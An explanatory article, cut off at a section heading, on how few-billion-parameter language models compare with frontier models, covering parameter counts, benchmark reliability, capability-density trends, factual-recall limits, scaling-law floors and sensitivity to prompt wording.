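# Where few-billion-parameter language models still fall short of frontier models

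## What small and frontier models are, and why the difference matters

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A chat assistant writes its answer by drawing one token after another from these probabilities. What the model has learned is stored in its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. A model's size is its number of parameters. A small model has roughly one to ten billion and can run on a laptop, sometimes on a phone. A frontier model is one of the strongest general models at a given date, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and runs in a data centre.

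Small models have improved quickly, and on many standard tests they now match much larger predecessors. They still trail frontier models on long tasks, long inputs, less common languages and several other things. It is unclear whether better training will close those gaps or whether some abilities require more parameters. One forecasting argument depends partly on the answer. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive included a "genome anchor", which assumes that such a system could have about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, or some 750 million. If models several times that size fail because they are too small, that assumption is hard to defend.

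### How training makes a model

In pre-training, the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to make the token that came next in the text more probable. Liquid AI pre-trained its 2.6-billion-parameter model LFM2.5-2.6B on about 34 trillion tokens, or roughly 13,000 per parameter (*Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B*, 2026).

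A pre-trained model can continue any document, but it does not reliably answer questions or carry out requests until it has been post-trained. Liquid AI began post-training with two rounds of supervised fine-tuning, which is next-token prediction on worked examples, with a heavy share of tool use and web search. It then trained a separate specialist for each domain (mathematics, code, tool use and others) and distilled the specialists into one model. Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher, usually a larger or more specialised model. The student can learn from the probabilities the teacher gives to all the possible tokens at each point, which carry more information than the text alone. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the outcome, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more probable. Liquid AI ran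 these attempts inside existing agent harnesses, the software that lets a model call tools, read the results and continue for many turns. This training, the data and the architecture together make up the recipe, which is everything that goes into a model except its parameter count.

Thinking mode changes how a trained model uses its parameters by having it write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Often the same model can run with the mode on or off. OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5 1B*, for example, describes a single model that works as a fast assistant with the mode off and as a slower reasoner with it on.

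Turning on thinking can improve a model more than adding parameters does. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a Progress Index, a statistical estimate of general ability from results on many tests. The company's *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B at 262 with thinking off and 303 at the highest effort, a gain of 41 points. It lists the 7-billion-parameter version of K2 Horizon, a family of open models from Abu Dhabi, at 263. *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)*, also from Artificial Analysis, lists the 3.7-billion version at 242, so nearly doubling the parameters went with a gain of 21 points. Very small models may benefit less from thinking, since Qwen3.5 2B rises only from 171 to 177, though one model is weak evidence.

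Thinking also requires a model to generate a lot of text. According to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026), the 2-billion-parameter model generated about 390 million tokens to complete the company's test suite, while Alibaba's 397-billion-parameter flagship of the same generation generated 86 million. A small model may therefore not be as cheap to run as its size suggests.

### Counting parameters

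Names round down, to begin with. MiniCPM5-2B has 2.6 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-4B has 4.7 billion and Qwen3.5-9B has 9.7 billion.

Google's Gemma 4 E4B and E2B store about 8 billion and 5.1 billion parameters. The "E" stands for "effective", and Google DeepMind gives the effective counts as 4.5 billion and 2.3 billion. The counts differ because of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. A standard model looks up a token's embedding once, at the start. These two models give every layer its own small embedding for each of the 262,000 tokens in the vocabulary, which requires very large tables. The model reads only one row of a table for each token, so the tables take up storage without adding much computation.

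Mixture-of-experts models widen the discrepancy further. They split part of each layer into many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Gemma 4 26B A4B has 128 experts and uses eight at a time, plus one that is always on. It stores 25.2 billion parameters in total but uses only 3.8 billion, its active parameters, for any one token. Smaller models also use this design, such as Liquid AI's LFM2.5-8B-A1B, which has 8.3 billion total and 1.5 billion active parameters according to Artificial Analysis.

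The active parameter count largely determines a model's speed, but the total is the right figure for judging whether an ability fits into a few billion parameters, because experts that aren't used for a given token still store something the model learned, and so do lookup tables. By total count, Gemma 4 E4B is a small model and Gemma 4 26B A4B is not. Other boundaries are also in use. Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-1B* sorts open models into "tiny" (up to 4 billion parameters) and "small" (4 to 40 billion), while for its phone tests the same company counts a model as small if it fits into 8 gigabytes of memory after compression.

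The developers of the strongest closed models do not publish parameter counts, but the largest open models give some idea of the scale. Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, says its Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, in an announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. That is about a thousand times as many as MiniCPM5-2B has. Nobody outside OpenAI can say what the ratio is for GPT-6 Astra, so comparing a small model with a closed frontier model cannot by itself show how much of the performance gap is due to size.

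### The small models of 2026

A handful of models recur in the evidence.

| Model | Developer | Released | Total parameters | Longest input accepted (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Alibaba | March 2026 | 4.7 billion | 262,000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Alibaba | March 2026 | 9.7 billion | 262,000 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Google DeepMind | April 2026 | 5.1 billion | 128,000 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Google DeepMind | April 2026 | 8 billion | 128,000 |
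| K2 Horizon 3.7B | MBZUAI | September 2026 | 3.7 billion | 524,000 |
| K2 Horizon 7B | MBZUAI | September 2026 | 7 billion | 524,000 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | OpenBMB | September 2026 | 2.6 billion | 131,000 |
| LFM3-1.7B | Liquid AI | October 2026 | 1.7 billion | 262,000 |

Other developers often compare their own models with the two Qwen models. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI, 2026) released K2 Horizon's training data and code along with its parameters, so outsiders can inspect how it was trained. The 3.7-billion-parameter K2 Horizon model has the highest Progress Index score among models with up to 4 billion parameters, ahead of MiniCPM5-2B at 221 and LFM3-1.7B at 216.

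The newest small models are much stronger at some tasks than others. ASCII.jp, a Japanese technology site, gives Liquid AI's own figures for LFM3-1.7B beside those for Qwen3.5-9B, a model more than five times its size. The smaller model leads by 71.39 to 62.83 on BFCL v4, a test of calling external tools correctly, and by about nine points on operating a web browser. It trails by 63.37 to 80.40 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and by 65.56 to 87.11 on finding information in a text of 128,000 tokens. Training aimed at agents has evidently made the model good at using tools, but not comparably good at recalling knowledge or reading long inputs.

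### The overall distance

Models are usually compared by their score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of tests that Artificial Analysis runs itself under common settings. According to the company, version 5 has nine tests, almost entirely in English, that cover knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, with each area given a quarter of the weight. The company often revises the mix, and scores can then fall steeply even though the models' parameters haven't changed. Qwen3.5-9B scored 32 in March 2026 and an estimated 15 on version 4.2 in September. MiniCPM5-2B dropped from 23 on version 4.1.1 to 15 on version 4.2, as Artificial Analysis (2026) noted, warning against comparing the two scores. A day after that note, 智东西's launch report, *2B参数！国产“小钢炮”模型开源，打赢12B谷歌Gemma 4* (2026), still gave the score as 23. Because of such changes, Sebastian Raschka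 stores a version and a date with every score in *AA Intelligence Index*.

On version 4.3, the edition of September 2026, the reported scores are 14 for MiniCPM5-2B and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. Shortly before Opus 5.5 came out, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) had the two leaders at 53. The best very small model of the month thus had about a quarter of the leader's score. (LFM3-1.7B has a 6 in Artificial Analysis' *Liquid AI*, but on version 5.0.2, so the 6 and the 14 do not belong side by side.)

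An average like this hides how much the gap between small and frontier models varies by test. On GDPval-AA v2, a set of real work tasks with a human baseline of 1,000 points, Artificial Analysis gives MiniCPM5-2B a score of 831. Gemma 4 E4B scores 178 with three times the parameters, so the training recipe clearly matters a lot here. On CritPt, a test of physics reasoning, MiniCPM5-2B scores zero. On GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long professional documents, it fully passes 1% of the tasks, compared with 31% for GPT-6 Astra.

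### Why small differences grow

That last result may reflect a small difference in reliability rather than a difference in kind, because probabilities multiply. Suppose a job has k parts and a model gets each part right with probability p, independently of the others. The model then gets the whole job right with probability p^k. For a job of 100 parts, that is 37% when p is 99% and 0.6% when p is 95%, so a difference of four percentage points per part makes success on the whole job about sixty times less likely.

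A model's chance of completing a job falls to one half when the job has k = ln 0.5 / ln p parts, where p is the chance of getting each part right. That is about 69 parts when p is 99%, and 13 or 14 when p is 95%. For p close to 1, k is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate about doubles the length of job a model can complete half the time.

GDP.pdf works this way, since an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. The test has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task. If the criteria were independent and equally hard, a model that met 91% of them would pass 31% of the time, and one that met 70% would pass 1% of the time. A thirtyfold gap in pass rate would then reflect a much smaller gap in the share of criteria met.

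Independence rarely holds. Failures tend to cluster in the hard tasks, which pushes the share of perfect results above p^k. In a task with successive steps, an early mistake can spoil later steps and push the share below p^k, unless the model notices and fixes the mistake. The rule is therefore only a first estimate, and departures from it are informative. But it is enough to show why a score near zero on a test that requires many things at once does not establish that a model lacks an ability.

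### Scores that developers report

Much of what is known about small models comes from the companies that make them, and their figures need care even when reported honestly. For example, Liquid AI's August 2026 announcement of LFM2.5-2.6B compares the model with Gemma 4 E2B and E4B and Qwen3.5-4B and 9B on twelve tests. LFM2.5-2.6B is the smallest model in the table and comes first on half of the tests. One of the widest margins is on IFStruct, an instruction-following test, where it scores 85.49 and Qwen3.5-4B scores 36.25.

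A group of outside testers then tried to reproduce the table and posted a request for the missing settings on the model's page at Liquid AI. They ran the same Qwen3.5-4B with the same random seeds and got 86.00, 61.50 or 16.00 on IFStruct, depending only on how they set thinking mode and how the software separated the reasoning from the final answer. With the settings that gave 86.00, the 49-point lead disappears. On BFCL v4 they measured 49.43 for LFM2.5-2.6B, against the published 56.88. They point to a discrepancy in temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of tokens. Liquid AI's code sets the temperature to 0.001, but the software that runs the model raises it to 0.01. This alone seems unlikely to account for a seven-point gap. The testers' results don't prove the published numbers wrong, and their own runs deserve the same scrutiny. But the results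 do show that a score reported without its settings can be off by more than the differences people want to read from it. Liquid AI's own figure for Qwen3.5-9B on BFCL v4 went from 60.13 in August to 62.83 in October.

The developer also chooses the tests. According to eWeek's *MiniCPM5-2B Tops Larger AI Models in OpenBMB Tests*, MiniCPM5-2B scores 46.4 to Qwen3.5-4B's 33.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming repairs, but 14.4 to Qwen3.5-4B's 28.2 on the related SWE-bench Pro. An announcement that reported only one of these results could make either model look better. Independent measurements are a better guide where they exist, and they can be less favourable. In its developer's table, LFM2.5-2.6B rivals larger siblings of Qwen3.5 2B, but on the Progress Index it scores 171, six points below Qwen3.5 2B itself.

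## How to tell a training gap from a size gap

When a small model trails a frontier model on a task, the gap is recipe-limited if a better training recipe would close it without adding parameters. The gap is scale-limited if the model has too few parameters for any recipe to close it. Many gaps are probably a mix of the two.

A single small model that does a task well proves that its size is enough. Failures are much weaker evidence that a size is too small, even when many models fail, because a later training recipe may succeed. A claim that a gap is scale-limited therefore needs evidence that many different recipes stop at about the same point and that larger models go past it.

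Researchers can look for signs of a training gap or a size gap in five ways. They can compare several sizes of one model family, compare models of the same size from different years, train a small model directly on the skill it lacks, let a small model compute for longer before it answers, or use a fitted formula to estimate how well a model of a given size would do with unlimited data.

### Several sizes, one recipe

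A size ladder is a set of models of different sizes from one developer and generation. The developer trains them on much the same data with much the same methods, so differences between their scores should mostly come from size. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemma 4 gives such a ladder, and four of its tests cover known weaknesses of small models. MMMLU consists of exam questions in many languages. In τ²-bench, the model acts as a customer-service agent, talking to a simulated user and calling tools. In MRCR, it has to find the right one of eight similar passages in a 128,000-token conversation. BIG-Bench Extra Hard consists of difficult reasoning problems.

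| Model | Parameters stored | Parameters used per token | MMMLU | τ²-bench | MRCR | BIG-Bench Extra Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 5.1 billion | 2.3 billion | 67.4% | 24.5% | 19.1% | 21.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 billion | 4.5 billion | 76.6% | 42.2% | 25.4% | 33.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 billion | 12 billion | 83.4% | 69.0% | 43.4% | 53.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 25.2 billion | 3.8 billion | 86.3% | 68.2% | 44.1% | 64.8% |
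| Gemma 4 31B | 30.7 billion | 30.7 billion | 88.4% | 76.9% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B (no thinking) | 27 billion | 27 billion | 70.7% | 16.2% | 13.5% | 19.3% |

Size helps on every test, and it reduces errors by similar proportions. From E2B to 31B, a sixfold increase in stored parameters, errors fall by 64% on MMMLU, 67% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, 69% on τ²-bench and 58% on MRCR. The gains in points differ much more, with the MMMLU score rising by 21 points and the BIG-Bench Extra Hard score by more than 52. This doesn't show that reasoning depends on size far more than multilingual knowledge does, because E2B made fewer errors on MMMLU to begin with. Comparing models of different sizes can show that size helps, but the number of points gained is a poor guide to which skill depends on size the most.

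Gemma 4 26B A4B, the mixture-of-experts model, does about as much computation per token as E4B but stores about three times as many parameters. It leads E4B by 10 points on MMMLU, 26 on τ²-bench, 19 on MRCR and 32 on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Too little computation per token therefore doesn't fully explain E4B's lower scores, and the number of stored parameters seems to matter even for reasoning. Computation probably matters too, since the 12B model ties with 26B A4B on τ²-bench and MRCR while storing half as many parameters and doing three times the computation per token.

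The comparison with E4B, however, does not isolate the effect of size. About 3.5 billion of E4B's parameters are in lookup tables, which contribute less than ordinary layers. The layers restricted to nearby text cover 512 tokens in E4B and 1,024 in 26B A4B. MRCR fills E4B's entire 128,000-token input limit but only half of 26B A4B's. E4B also has to handle audio. The model card does not give the number of training tokens for each size or explain the role of distillation. If Google DeepMind put more effort into the larger models, part of the apparent effect of size is due to the training recipe.

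A more basic limitation is that a ladder's results apply only to its own training recipe. E4B beats the older Gemma 3 27B on all four tests with less than a third of the parameters. Within about a year of Gemma 3, E4B reached 42% on τ²-bench, a score that the Gemma 3 ladder would have suggested required more than 27 billion parameters. But Gemma 3 27B ran without thinking, so some of E4B's lead comes from extra computation rather than better use of its parameters.

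The still smaller E2B also beats Gemma 3 27B on most of the tests in the model card. It trails on three: MMLU-Pro (60.0% to 67.6%), MMMLU, and MMMU-Pro, which adds images. All three are broad academic exams that require a lot of knowledge. E2B leads on competition mathematics, 37.5% to 20.8%.

### One size, several years

A comparison between models of the same size from different years varies the training recipe but not the parameter count. If the newer models score higher, the old recipe was at least part of what limited the older ones.

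Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, turned this comparison into a single number, capability density. They trained small reference models and fitted a curve S = f(N) that gives the test score S of a reference model with N parameters. Reading the curve backwards gives any other model's effective size, which is the number of parameters a reference model would need for the same score. Density is the effective size divided by the actual size:

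ρ = f⁻¹(S) / N

A 4-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

The reference models had only 5 million to 800 million parameters, and models that small mostly score near chance on the tests. Xiao and colleagues therefore built the curve in two steps. The first function predicts the loss on the correct answer (a measure of how low a probability the model assigns it) from the number of parameters and training tokens. The second, an S-shaped function fitted with the help of larger published models, predicts the test score from that loss.

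They then calculated the density of 29 open models, all before post-training, on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density at time t, in days, followed

ln ρ_max = A·t + B

with A at about 0.007. Doubling takes ln 2 / 0.007 days, which is 99 days or about 3.3 months. MiniCPM-1-2.4B, for instance, matched Mistral-7B four months after Mistral's release with 35% of the parameters. A later version of the paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, it covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months.

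If that rate held for every ability, size would hardly be an obstacle, because the parameters needed for a given score would fall about elevenfold each year. The rate calls for caution, though, because it follows the densest model at each date, not the typical one. The effective sizes of good models are also extrapolations, since they lie far above 800 million parameters. Xiao and colleagues develop the MiniCPM models themselves, and they acknowledge that the rate depends on the choice of tests and reference models.

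The choice of tests matters a great deal. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) argued that the number of facts a model holds per parameter should not keep rising the way its skills do. A model can apply one method of reasoning to many problems, but it can't work out the year a provincial museum opened, so it has to store it. The research Li draws on puts storage capacity at roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, a 4-billion-parameter model could hold one or two gigabytes of facts, even if it stored nothing else.

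Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, from national capitals to the research fields of little-cited computer scientists, and later dropped 89 that were ambiguous or wrong. Across 93 open models ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rises by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, and size alone accounts for 91% of the variance in accuracy. In mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count predicts accuracy better than the active count, as expected if every expert stores facts.

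To test for progress over time, Li fitted a second regression to 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁·log₁₀ N + β₂·months

If density doubled every 3.5 months, a model of fixed size would gain β₁ × log₁₀ 2 / 3.5 each month. With β₁ at 0.149, that is about 0.013 a month, or 15 percentage points a year. The fitted monthly gain, β₂, is 0.0013 (95% confidence interval −0.0004 to 0.0033), or 1.6 points a year.

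That rules out the Densing Law's rate for factual recall, but not slower progress. Factual density would double about every 14 months at the upper end of the interval and about every three years at the central estimate. It's fair to say that the data so far show almost no gain, but not that no gain is possible.

Li also ran the time regression on scores that developers had published for other tests. At fixed size, scores rose by about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, 0.8 on MMLU-Pro and 0.6 on the older MMLU. Scores on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, rose by 0.03 points a month, though only ten models had a score. Small models have been improving faster on tests that depend more on reasoning.

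Li's paper needed outside checking, and got it. Benjamin and Lawrence, in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reproduced the first version from its code. They found that the code set negative scores to zero although the paper claimed otherwise, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, so the method is a poor way to size closed models. (Li has since changed the scoring and cleaned the questions.)

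The time trend stayed flat in all of their checks. It was within 0.004 a month of zero when they allowed for differences between developers, left out thinking variants and changed the scoring. Benjamin and Lawrence are suspicious of the Densing Law paper, but they object to Li's claim to have falsified it, because Xiao and colleagues never meant the law to cover recall of obscure facts. Their objection seems right, since the two regressions measure different things and can both be roughly correct.

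Greater caution in newer models is unlikely to explain Li's result. The current scoring counts a refusal as ignorance, which could make newer, more cautious models appear to know less than they do. But the first version subtracted a point for each wrong answer, which favours cautious models, and it gave a trend of −0.0010 a month.

Two models from Alibaba show the same split. On the version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index used in March 2026, Qwen3-4B-2507 scored 18 and its successor, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 27. On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, they answered 12.7% and 12.8% of questions correctly, and the larger Qwen3.5-9B answered 14.7%. A generation of better training thus raised the index score by half but barely changed factual accuracy, while doubling the parameters added about two points to accuracy. This is only one pair of models, but the result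 fits Li's regression.

This kind of comparison misleads when the newer model was trained on the test or close imitations of it. It also misleads when the newer model reasons for longer before answering, because then the amount of computation has changed as well as the training. Both problems affect tests of obscure facts less than tests of mathematics, which is another reason to take the difference between facts and mathematics seriously.

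### Training on the missing skill

The most direct test is to train a small model on a skill it is bad at, without changing its size, and see how much it improves. Researchers must measure the improvement on held-out variants, which are problems of the same kind that differ from the training examples in a way that matters.

Suppose a model often ignores instructions about format. Training on thousands of requests to avoid commas will teach it to avoid commas. If it also obeys a request to end every sentence with a colour, though no training example contained such a request, it has learned something more general, and its parameter count was not the cause of the earlier failures.

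The meaning of a success depends on how different the variants are. A familiar problem with new numbers tests little beyond memory of the template. A problem with a new structure tests more, and one from another field tests even more. A careful experiment includes variants with several degrees of difference and reports how quickly the score falls as the difference grows.

Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may be too small or the training examples may have been too few or too narrow. In reinforcement learning, a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from, so it may not improve at all on a hard task. Training a larger model on the same examples can help distinguish these causes. If the larger model learns the general skill and the small one only memorises the examples, size is the more likely explanation.

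Successfully training a small model on one skill may not show that it can combine that skill with others, because all its skills share the same parameters. Li treats the parameter count as the sum of three shares, for facts, procedures and language, so a larger share for one leaves less for the others. Researchers could train ten copies of a small model on ten different skills, succeed every time, and still not know whether a single copy can hold all ten. Frontier models are useful largely because each one has all of these skills.

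Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B is strong at tool use but scores much lower on science questions and long inputs. Perhaps the model is too small to do all three well, or perhaps Liquid AI did not train it much on the other two. To find out which, an experimenter would have to add the missing training and check whether tool use got worse.

### More computation for each answer

A small model does little computation per token, but it can generate more tokens. If generating more tokens lets it catch up, then it had enough parameters, and the gap came from too little computation.

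Qwen3.5-4B, like its 2-billion-parameter sibling, already generates far more text than Alibaba's 397-billion-parameter flagship: about 240 million tokens on Artificial Analysis' index, against 86 million. Generating a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each active parameter, so the total is about

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens generated

The flagship is a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, which gives 2.9 × 10¹⁸ operations. Qwen3.5-4B, with 4.7 billion parameters, comes to 2.3 × 10¹⁸. Qwen3.5-9B generated about 260 million tokens and comes to 5.0 × 10¹⁸, well above the flagship. These estimates are rough because they leave out reading the questions and attending to earlier tokens. Still, the small models were clearly not short of computation on this test, so their remaining gap to the flagship must have other causes, such as fewer stored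 parameters, a weaker training recipe or inefficient reasoning.

Longer thinking improves factual recall only slightly. Li compared 30 models with thinking on and off. Thinking raised accuracy on the factual questions for 18 of them, and the average gain across all 30 was 2.3 percentage points. The benefit was largest for moderately obscure facts and vanished for the most obscure ones. Thinking evidently helps a model retrieve facts it has stored but cannot supply facts it never stored.

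A model can look facts up instead of recalling them, and Google DeepMind tested this on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Search raised Gemma 4 26B A4B from 8.7% to 17.2% and the 31B model from 19.5% to 26.5%, so the gap between them only narrowed from 10.8 points to 9.3. Neither model is small by total parameters, and the model card gives no such scores for E2B and E4B, so it is unknown whether search would help those two more.

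Repeated attempts are another way to use more computation, and they can make a small model look better than it is. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994). This is useful if a program can check the answers, as it can with much code. If nobody can tell which of the 100 answers is right, the model is still right only 5% of the time. A result from many attempts should therefore count as evidence about the model only if the same way of choosing among them would be available in real use.

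A model can also do more computation without generating more text. Looped models pass each token through the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters.

### The floor in the scaling law

The remaining method is theoretical. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. The loss is the average of −ln p over a body of text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Its unit is the nat, and lower is better. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind proposed the form

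L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having finitely many parameters, and the third is the penalty for having finitely much data.

As D grows without limit, the third term goes to zero, and what remains is

L(N, ∞) = E + A/N^α

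This is the floor. However much data the developer adds, a model with N parameters stays A/N^α above E.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated the constants as E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these values, A/N^α is 0.2205 for a model with 4 billion parameters and 0.0323 for one with a trillion. So even with unlimited data, the smaller model's loss stays 0.188 nats per token above the larger one's.

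That difference of 0.188 means the trillion-parameter model gives the correct next token a probability about 21% higher, on a geometric average, since e^0.188 is about 1.21. Over 100 tokens, the probability it gives the whole passage is about 150 million times higher.

The formula also suggests that some developers have already brought their models close to the lowest loss possible at their size. For LFM2.5-2.6B, trained on 34 trillion tokens, the data penalty is 0.023 nats and the size penalty is 0.256, eleven times as large. If the formula still held at that many tokens, training the model on more of the same text would reduce its loss very little.

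But the fit may not hold for a trillion parameters and unlimited data. Besiroglu and colleagues read the values for 240 training runs off a published chart. The original experiments used at most 500 billion tokens and models of up to about 16 billion parameters, and a trillion-parameter model is about 60 times the size of the largest of these. Shape of Code's *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) also reported errors in how Besiroglu and colleagues had extracted the data. The estimate of the gap does not seem very sensitive to such problems, as Hoffmann's original constants give a gap of 0.190 nats. The two sets of constants differ mainly in E and the data term, neither of which affects the difference between two floors.

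The form of the equation is a more serious uncertainty, because it assumes that the penalties for size and data simply add up. *Skaling* (2026) compared this additive form with one in which size and data interact. In predicting the loss of models outside the range of sizes used for fitting, the additive form had an error of 1.48 in one comparison, against 0.47 for the interacting form, and 4.32 against 0.87 in another. If size and data do interact, the floor at unlimited data could be higher or lower than the additive formula implies.

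Even the value of N depends on whether embedding parameters are counted. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes much of the disagreement between those two laws to this choice. For Gemma 4 E4B, which has unusually large embedding tables, the size penalty is 0.17 nats with embeddings counted (N = 8 billion) and 0.21 nats without them (N = 4.5 billion).

Even if the 0.19 nats figure is right, it applies to only one training recipe, because A, α and E depend on the architecture and text that DeepMind used in 2022. A better architecture or better data would change these constants. A scale-limited gap has to persist under every recipe, so the formula gives a reason to expect such gaps but cannot show that any particular gap is scale-limited.

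Loss is also an imperfect measure of capability. It is an average over all tokens, many of them easy, so we can't tell from it whether the 0.19 nats come mostly from rare names and dates or from the decisive steps of an argument. The formula also leaves out post-training and thinking, which can change what a model can do without moving it along this curve. Finally, the S-shaped function that Xiao and colleagues use to turn loss into scores is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so the same difference in loss could change scores a lot on one test and barely at all on another.

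### How scores and comparisons mislead

That flatness affects all the comparisons above that rely on test scores. Li's tiers show how strong the effect can be, since they all measure recall of facts and differ only in how obscure the facts are. For each tenfold increase in parameters, accuracy rises by 7 percentage points on the easiest tier, by 30 on the fourth and by 2 on the hardest. The gains are small at both ends because nearly every model recalls the easiest facts and hardly any recalls the hardest. Someone who tested only the easiest tier would conclude that small models had almost caught up. So when a small model matches a large one on an old test, it helps to check whether both are near the maximum score.

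Pass/fail scoring can have the opposite effect, making steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Among the Gemma 4 models, the τ²-bench score rises from 24.5% for E2B to 42.2% for E4B and 69.0% for the 12B model, which might suggest an abrupt change in ability between 8 and 12 billion parameters. But if each task required ten correct steps, independent of one another, those scores would correspond to success rates of 87%, 92% and 96% on a single step, a much more gradual increase.

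In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed that an ability can seem to appear abruptly above a certain model size because of how researchers score it. Many researchers believed that abilities such as arithmetic appeared this way, but they had usually given credit only for answers that were right in every digit. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored how close each answer came, the same models improved smoothly with size. An apparent threshold in model size should therefore not count as a minimum until someone has checked it with a score that gives partial credit.

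A small model distilled from a large teacher may owe its ability to patterns that only the teacher could find in the raw data. Such a model is still good evidence that the ability fits into 4 billion parameters, but it is not evidence that developers could have produced the ability without ever training a larger model. Distillation also does not guarantee an efficient student. Xiao and colleagues found that models made by distilling or pruning larger ones usually had a lower density than the originals, although their data end in 2024 and methods have changed since.

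Finally, a better training recipe can improve small models and still widen the gap, because developers use it on large models too. From the Qwen3 generation to Qwen3.5, Artificial Analysis measured gains of 2.5 index points for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters, then 0.8 billion), 3 for the next (1.7, then 2), 9 for the 4-billion model and 15 for the largest of the four (8, then 9). The gap between the smallest and the largest grew from 10.5 points to 23. Small models can keep reaching the level of earlier frontier models without getting any closer to the current ones. For the genome anchor, a small model's absolute level matters more than its distance from the frontier, because the assumption is about how many parameters a certain ability requires.

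## Following many instructions at once and coping with rewording

Suppose someone asks a model for a summary with exactly three bullet points, at most 60 words and no mention of prices. The model can fail in two ways. Prompt sensitivity means it does well with one phrasing of the request but badly with another that means the same. A multi-constraint failure means it follows each instruction on its own but misses at least one when given all three together.

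### Sensitivity to wording and format

The usual measure of prompt sensitivity is the spread, the best score minus the worst over a set of prompts with the same meaning:

spread = max S(pᵢ) − min S(pᵢ)

In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues introduced FormatSpread, a method that estimates how much a model's accuracy varies with prompt formatting, such as spacing, separators and capital letters. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) reports that they found differences of up to 76 points. It also cites a 2024 comparison of plain text with three kinds of markup on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. No format was always best, and GPT-4 was less sensitive to the format but still affected by it.

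More capable models may be less affected by rewording simply because they assign higher probabilities to their answers. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) measured how strongly Gemma 4 favours the first of two documents that disagree. The direction of the bias was the same in all ten conditions, but its strength ranged from 0.172 to 0.884 nats depending on surface wording, such as "is the system" or "represents our system". A rewording that raises an answer's log-odds by 0.884 would increase its probability from 50% to 71%, but from 98% to only 99.2%. The same bias could therefore cause much more variation in a weak model's results than in a strong one's.

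Spreads are also easy to overestimate, because the best and worst of several noisy scores differ even when the prompts make no difference. Eliav gave five models a fictional encyclopaedia in four formats and asked 20 questions three times each. If a model's true accuracy were 90% in every format and its 60 answers in each format were independent, the expected spread would be about 8 points. Gemini Flash's spreads of 5 and 6.7 points on very long texts are therefore little evidence that format affected its accuracy. Claude Haiku's spread of 48 points on a text of 128,000 tokens is far too large to be noise. It got 38% of the answers right in plain text and 82 to 87% in the other formats. No model showed a real difference on texts of up to 64,000 tokens.

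In a second experiment, Eliav's models wrote a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules. The share of rules they followed differed by at most about five percentage points between plain text and markdown (simple formatting with hash signs and asterisks). Gemini Flash did much worse when the rules were written as prose, by 18 points at 40 rules, and its replies often contained a fragment of reasoning about the rules instead of an essay. This looks like a fault in how the model separates its reasoning from its answer, and it has no obvious connection to model size.

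Eliav's study includes only one open family at two sizes, Qwen with 27 and 35 billion parameters. Moving 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message changed the larger model's compliance by 5.1 points and the smaller one's by 1.8. But the two are close in size and neither is small, so this result provides little evidence about whether a model with 4 billion parameters is more sensitive to such changes than a frontier model. The evidence that small models are unusually sensitive to wording comes mostly from the older comparisons of weak and strong models.

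### What the common tests measure

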